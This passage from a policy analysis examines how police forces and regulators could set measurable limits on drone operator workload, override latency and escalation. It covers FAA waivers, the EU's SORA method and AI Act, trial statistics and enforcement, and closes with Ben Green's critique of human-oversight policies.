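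### Safe flight and attention to people

The FAA looks mainly at aviation risk. According to Zoldi, applicants must show that going from one aircraft to three does not raise the risk of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground, and that communication, situation awareness and crew coordination remain sound as workload rises. The FAA does not use a standard template because automation and controls differ so much between manufacturers.

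A pilot could meet these requirements while paying little attention to the people on camera. The fan-out formula shows how different flying drones is from watching people through them. If a drone on its way home needs a five-second check after each minute left alone, one operator can supervise 13 drones (60/5 + 1). If a drone is watching a man who may be armed, the operator can look away for five seconds at most, and then needs ten seconds to understand what has changed. The limit is then 1.5 (5/10 + 1), which in practice means one drone. These times are assumptions, but no plausible figures would make the two limits equal.

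A force should therefore state how many drones a pilot may have in the air and, separately, how many scenes that pilot may be responsible for watching. It should also decide what happens to a camera when nobody is watching its feed. If the camera keeps recording, people on the ground are under surveillance without anyone checking whether there is still a reason to record them.

### Sharing the requests

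A shared pool lets any free operator answer the next request. Suppose four operators each supervise their own drones, requests arrive at random, and each operator is busy 70% of the time with requests that take 30 seconds on average. In a standard queueing model, a request waits 70 seconds on average. If the four share one queue, the average wait falls to 11 seconds, because a request no longer waits for one busy operator while another is free.

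The advantage of pooling shrinks if the new operator has to catch up. If that adds 5 seconds to every request, the average wait rises to 30 seconds. With 10 extra seconds, the operators are busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises to 128 seconds, longer than with separate queues. Pools therefore suit short, self-contained questions, such as whether a landing area is clear. A pilot who has followed a suspect since the start of a call should normally keep control of the drone.

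Operators also have to be willing to hand work to colleagues. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* examined how ten experienced drone operators made this decision in a simulated delivery task, and how trust and self-confidence might affect it. A police force can't assume that an overloaded operator will ask for help just because a colleague is available.

Pooling operators gives less protection when one event affects many machines at once. Waymo had a worldwide pool of staff, but a power cut in one city still produced more requests than they could answer promptly.

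### Choosing which request comes first

Priority rules can prevent some requests from being answered late. In this example, four requests arrive almost together, with A first, and each takes 30 seconds to answer.

| Request | Answer needed within | Answered in order of arrival | Answered by earliest deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 130 s | 30 s | 120 s |
| B | 95 s | 60 s | 90 s |
| C | 65 s | 90 s (late) | 60 s |
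| D | 32 s | 120 s (late) | 30 s |

The operator does the same amount of work either way, but meets all four deadlines only in the second case. If all four answers were due within 32 seconds, no order would help. The system should then start the fallback for the three requests it can't serve, instead of leaving them queued until their deadlines pass.

Some requests also depend on others. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Software that treats each car separately could permit one to move while another is still blocking it. Police drones sharing a landing site could have a similar problem.

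After the outage, Waymo told city supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems, according to SFCTA. It also told the state regulator that it can now mark a whole district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Replacing many separate requests with one piece of information helps prevent a surge, but a mistake in that information affects every car that relies on it.

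### Limiting active incidents and sending drones home

The simplest limit for a police force is one active incident per pilot. The pilot may still have a second drone in the air, either on its way to relieve the first or flying home after being replaced. When all the pilots are busy, the next call gets a patrol car without a drone, or a pilot leaves a less urgent scene after telling the officers there. Some calls go without a drone, but the force avoids telling officers that a drone is covering them when nobody is watching its video.

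Each operator should supervise fewer machines when conditions get worse. Rain or a weak network can double the interaction time, and by the earlier calculation, four drones are then too many. The force could stop new launches as soon as two requests are waiting. In December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after a surge in requests about dark traffic signals, and it has added an alert for such surges so that it can act sooner.

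Automatic return can bring back drones that no longer have a task. For example, a drone could go home if its call has closed and it hasn't been assigned another within a minute. It should alert the pilot first, who may be keeping it there for a reason not recorded in the software. Drones should also stagger their returns when a storm arrives. If they all come back together, the pilot may have to supervise several landings just as officers at several scenes lose their aerial view.

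## How can these properties be made conditions of deployment?

A police force that limits each pilot to one active incident can drop the limit on a busy night, unless someone outside the force makes the limit a condition of flying and checks that it is followed. Aviation regulators already attach conditions to drone flights. These cover collisions and lost radio links in detail but hardly address how fast a person must respond.

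### Four drones and no time limit in Revere

The FAA waiver for the police of Revere, Massachusetts, runs from July 2026 to July 2030 and lets one pilot fly up to four drones. The control software must provide "adequate health and position monitoring" and keep every drone inside the approved area. A fault in one drone must not interfere with the others. Each drone needs an independent flight termination system so that it can recover safely inside the area if the normal command system fails. Before every flight, the police must verify that the termination system works. They must also program each drone to return home if it loses its signal.

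Most of these clauses govern what the drones do without the pilot. No provision limits how long a pilot may take to notice a problem, stop a drone or correct a report to officers. None requires a drone to request human help when its software has low confidence about whom it is following. The closest provision to a deadline for the pilot requires them to contact air traffic control "immediately" if a runaway drone could endanger other aircraft.

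"Adequate" has no number attached either, so two inspectors could watch the same four-drone screen and disagree about whether it complied. The certificate makes the department's application part of the waiver, and a response limit could appear in the application, but the certificate does not require one.

The department must report any flight within 500 feet of an occupied aircraft and any event in which a drone "experiences a loss of control". It must also keep a record of flight times. If a drone follows the wrong person while obeying every command, neither report is required, and the record shows only how long it flew.

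Before a flight, the pilot should complete a checklist that includes whether the command signal is strong enough along the whole route. In urgent emergencies, when police most need drones, the pilot need only consider completing the checklist.

An older waiver, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) for the police of Fort Wayne, Indiana, is more specific, although it doesn't permit several drones per pilot. It lists seven values that the control station must display live, nearly the same list as the utility's. The police must stop flying as soon as they safely can if the satellite position becomes unreliable, another aircraft enters the area or the pilot loses two-way contact with an observer. Each drone needs a test flight after maintenance, including software upgrades. The two waivers come under different parts of the FAA's rules, so the shorter Revere list doesn't prove that the agency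 has relaxed its standards. But the Fort Wayne waiver shows that the FAA can already write stopping and retesting rules into a police waiver, and a response limit would fit the same format.

### Europe's risk method and its five-second limit

European regulators start from the risk of the particular flight. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, includes the EU version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Applicants assess the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and the chance of meeting other aircraft. This assessment gives a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger safeguards and proof. The overall target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

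SORA separates "integrity", the safety a measure provides, from "assurance", the proof that it works. For example, from level II upwards, the operator's screens and controls must be clear and must not cause unreasonable fatigue or lead the crew into errors. Inspection or analysis is enough proof at levels II and III, but levels IV and V require demonstrations or simulations.

Level VI is the only level at which the evaluation must also cover workload in emergencies, the likely delays in emergency procedures and the order of alarms. *OSO 20*, the equivalent rule from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, also requires these checks only at that level. A small police drone kept away from airports would usually be at a lower level. Even at level VI, the evaluators must assess the delays but don't have to compare them with a maximum.

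At the lower levels, an applicant can also offer flight hours as proof. Both versions give the example of 3,000 hours at level III. If the drone never went out of control in that time, the hours would support a rate below one loss of control per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence about the aircraft, but routine flights contain few emergencies, and 3,000 hours could pass without anyone testing whether the pilot would notice a drone following the wrong person.

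SORA sets numerical limits on one part of the delay. A pilot who can't see the drone needs another way to avoid approaching aircraft. *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), a copy of the method's annex on this problem, lists air traffic control and automatic detection systems among the alternatives to human sight. The version JARUS published in 2019 allows up to 5 seconds between the pilot's command and the drone's response where the collision risk is low, and 3 seconds where it is moderate.

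These limits cover only the delay after the pilot has decided what to do. In the earlier example, the drone had to begin braking within 6.75 seconds to avoid the crane. If the command link took the full 5 seconds, only 1.75 seconds would remain for the video to arrive and for the pilot to notice the crane, decide and press the button. If those steps took longer, the drone would hit the crane even though its link complied with the limit. Britain's rules on these links are still developing. The CAA consulted on a new policy for levels 1 to 3 between September 2025 and January 2026.

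Police forces can't adopt SORA as their whole standard, because it excludes privacy and covers only deaths among people on the ground and in other aircraft. European aviation law also leaves police flights to national governments, which may choose to apply the common rules.

### A US rule still under review

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many individual waivers with general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists public safety among the permitted uses. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from controlled sites, in FAA-approved areas. The US Department of Transportation calls the proposed rules performance-based, which generally means that they specify a result and let the operator choose the method. A limit on override latency would suit that approach well.

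The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the rule's final text since 10 July 2026, according to AVweb, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. The FAA reopened public comment in January on right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another. Those questions concern collisions, so a police force drafting its conditions has little reason to expect the rule to specify how quickly a pilot must correct a mistaken identification.

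### The AI Act's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to police supervision because it concerns software that affects people's rights. People overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state.

The list of high-risk police uses is narrower than it may sound. It includes matching faces at a distance against a database, assessing the reliability of evidence and estimating the risk that somebody will offend. It doesn't include a drone's flight software, which aviation law covers. A drone that follows a red jacket isn't matching anyone's body data against a database, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to it. Gunshot and weapon detectors that identify nobody are probably outside the list too. (The Act separately bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with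 exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped person.)

For face matching at a distance, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph, they will tend to miss the same false matches, and the second check will add much less. The Act lets EU or national law exempt the police, who are among the most likely users of such systems, where that law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

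Article 14 sets no time limits, but Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. One of these metrics could be the share of overrides made in time. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements for the listed uses, including those in policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines the 2012 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons but doesn't apply to police. Unlike the Revere waiver, the directive has an escalation rule with a fallback. A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended must ask for human input or end the engagement. The directive also requires realistic testing, but its main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment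 over the use of force", is as hard to measure as "adequate" monitoring.

### From a time budget to a written requirement

A testable requirement has seven parts: an event, the operating conditions, a measure, a limit, a pass rate, a fallback and the evidence that the force must produce. The limit has to come from the time budget, because otherwise a force could set it at whatever its current equipment achieves.

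Suppose a force finds that in 95% of its recorded calls, officers reached the person at least 40 seconds after the drone began to follow. It sets a 30-second limit for correcting a mistaken identity, which leaves 10 seconds in reserve. Of those 30 seconds, the picture may take 2 to reach the operator, the operator has 20 to notice the error and decide, and the officers have 8 to hear and acknowledge the correction.

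If tests show that operators need 35 seconds to notice and decide, the force could improve the display, keep patrol cars further away until the pilot has confirmed the identity, or do without the function. Raising the limit to 45 seconds wouldn't solve the problem, because officers would reach the wrong man first.

In the other 5% of calls, officers arrive in less than 40 seconds. If operators also miss the 30-second limit in 5% of cases, the correction could come too late in up to 10% of cases. For those calls, officers could treat the person's identity as unconfirmed until the pilot has rechecked it and told them so.

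The table gives one requirement for each property. The numbers are examples that a force would have to replace with its own.

| Part | Display | Override latency | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | The video freezes or falls behind | The drone starts to follow the wrong person and raises no alarm | The drone can't tell which of two people it was following |
| Operating conditions | Day, night and weak network, with any screen open | Day and night, at any hour of the shift, with one active scene and one drone flying home | Day, night, rain and crowds, with the same workload |
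| Measure | Age of the picture when the warning appears | Time from the event until officers acknowledge the correction | Time from the event to the drone's request |
| Limit | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds, which leaves a lead time of 30 |
| Pass rate | 99% of trials | 95% of trials | 95% of trials |
| Fallback | The display removes the tracking box and marks the picture as old | If the pilot can't reach the officers, a dispatcher withdraws the identification on a second channel | If nobody answers within 12 seconds, the system tells officers that the identity is unconfirmed |
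| Evidence | Camera time stamps and a recording of the screen | Logs from the station and the drone, and the radio recording | Logs of requests, and labels from two reviewers who haven't seen the machine's confidence |

The 12 seconds in the escalation column follow from the same limit. If the request is made at 10 seconds and answered by 22, 8 seconds remain for the radio call.

The display requirement makes the system show the technical warning on time, but an operator can still overlook it. A force can test for this with a method that Endsley developed for pilots. The tester freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screen and asks what is happening. The tester could ask a police operator whether the picture was live, whom the drone was following and what the officers had last heard.

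The requirements for override latency and escalation also need to limit excessive caution. The force could fail a system if operators interrupt more than, say, one in ten harmless events in the test, and could cap the number of needless requests per hour.

### Why 59 trials, or 299

The earlier figure of 59 missions without a failure, for a 95% success rate at 95% confidence, comes from a short calculation. If a system succeeds with probability p in each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For a system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time, that chance has to fall below 5%:

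0.95ⁿ < 0.05

The chance is 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59, so 59 independent trials without a failure are enough. For a success rate of 99%, the same calculation gives 299 trials.

A test that allows no failures is simple, but it rejects many good systems. One that truly succeeds 99% of the time would still have a 45% chance of failing somewhere in 59 trials. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer to good systems, at the price of more trials:

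| Failures allowed | Trials to support 95% | Trials to support 99% | Chance that a 99% system passes the 95% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The force has to choose a row before testing starts. If a supplier can restart the 59-trial test after failing it, a system that succeeds only 95% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The force should therefore count every attempt and require a real change to the system or the training before allowing another.

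Each operating condition also needs its own trials. Fifty daytime successes and nine at night don't show that the system works at night, because nine successes in a row support a success rate of only about 72%.

### One operator, many trials

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, like coin tosses. Repeated trials with one operator aren't, because the operator brings the same eyesight, training and habits to all of them.

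In a hypothetical force, one operator in five never notices when the drone silently switches to another person, while the others always do, so the force's true success rate is 80%. If testers run 59 trials on one randomly chosen operator, they have an 80% chance of seeing a perfect score. If they test 59 different operators once each, the chance is about two in a million.

Real differences are smaller, but they still reduce the value of repeated trials. Statisticians estimate the reduction with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per operator and r measures how alike one operator's results are. If six operators complete ten trials each and r is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 60 trials then count as about 16 independent ones, and 16 successes in a row support a rate of about 83%, compared with 95% for 60 independent successes.

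Most police forces don't have 59 drone pilots. Forces that use the same control station could pool their trials, or the supplier could recruit pilots from many agencies. A force with 12 pilots can also test them all. It then knows something about each of its own pilots, but it has to look at their results separately and test anyone it hires later.

Testers also need to vary the scenes. If they replay one recording to 59 operators, they learn only how people respond to that recording. An error that is easy to see in that recording, because a tall man replaces a short one, might be hard to see in another.

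### Checks after launch

A test before launch can't show how operators will perform after six quiet months, but the force can find out by running unannounced drills with simulated errors that can't send officers to a real person.

Drill results can trigger restrictions automatically. If operators still meet the 95% standard, they have about a 7.5% chance of failing at least three of 20 drills and a 1.6% chance of failing at least four. If their true success rate has dropped to 80%, those chances rise to 79% and 59%. After three failures, a force could limit each pilot to one drone, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. After four, it could suspend the function until it has found the cause.

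Some events should suspend a function at once, such as a case like Kenwood, where police held teenagers at gunpoint over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The Fort Wayne waiver requires a pilot who loses contact with an observer to stop flying. A similar condition could require a pilot who loses radio contact with officers to stop guiding them towards anyone.

To investigate such events, a force needs more than the monthly flight hours that Revere must record. The logs should record when the event began, what the display showed, what the operator did, whom the operator told and when that person acknowledged it. For face matching at a distance, the AI Act requires the log to identify the people who verified each result. Video is more intrusive than a list of times and commands, so a force could delete it sooner unless an incident is under review.

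Software updates need a separate rule because Fort Wayne's test flight would probably reveal that a drone could no longer hover, but not that a new software version requests pilot input less often. When an update affects the display, the tracking or the confidence scores, the force should repeat the relevant tests and keep using the old version until the new one passes. The force could install an urgent security fix immediately and go back to one drone per pilot until the tests are complete. These rules work only if the contract prevents the supplier from changing the software without notice.

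### Who could enforce the conditions

The FAA has the most direct sanction, because it can cancel the Revere waiver for any breach. But its job is aviation safety, so while it could plausibly set a time limit for avoiding a crane, it would find it harder to justify one for withdrawing a mistaken identification.

The FAA can also grant a newer kind of waiver without public comment, according to its *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), which gives first responder missions as one example. Revere's waiver is of a different kind. Applicants for the newer waiver should supply relevant documents, such as emergency procedures, a training programme, flight history and a risk analysis. The list doesn't include measurements of how quickly operators respond.

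A purchaser can demand those measurements before signing. FAA officials already urge police forces to contact them before buying drones, according to Zoldi, so that cities don't buy aircraft that can't legally fly the planned missions. A force could make payment depend on passing the tests, and reserve the right to read the logs and to cancel after repeated failures. The weakness is that the purchaser usually wants the equipment to pass. A small department may also have nobody who can tell whether 59 trials were independent or were all flown by the supplier's best pilot.

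A city council is further removed from the purchase. The Revere certificate does not waive any state law or local ordinance, and the police must show it to any state or municipal official who enforces local rules. A 2021 California law requires police to get their governing body's approval for a written policy on equipment that includes drones, and to report on its use every year. A council could include pass rates in such a policy and make the next approval depend on the drill results. It would need expert help and would have to be willing to refuse its own police chief.

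Courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, but they can insist on evidence. In 2020 England's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy didn't excuse this failure. A court could similarly ask a force for evidence that human override works as claimed, although it would need a legal duty as the basis for doing so. A written requirement would at least give judges a standard to check the logs against.

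### Does oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of government technology at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. They also help governments justify flawed tools and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the operator.

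The objection applies to police drones. A council worried about mistaken identity may be reassured to hear that a trained pilot can override the drone at any time. That could be true even if pilots caught only half of the drone's mistakes. After a wrongful arrest, the force could point out that the pilot could have overridden the drone but didn't.

A measured requirement partly answers this because a system can fail it, whereas no test result could count against a promise of "adequate" monitoring. If operators correct only 55 of 59 mistaken identities within 30 seconds, the function doesn't pass, and the force has a published reason not to use it. Green himself proposes something similar. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, then submit both justifications to democratic review.

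The reply holds only if deployment can really be refused. If the supplier chooses easy faults, or the force lowers the pass rate after seeing the results, the test becomes another way to justify a decision already made. Someone other than the supplier or the force should therefore choose the faults, and the function should stay off until it has passed.

Part of Green's objection applies even when a test is well run. Fifty-nine timely corrections show that pilots can stop a drone from leading officers to the wrong person, but not that police should send a camera to a complaint about loud music. A council should first decide which uses it would accept if the system worked perfectly, then pay to test only those.
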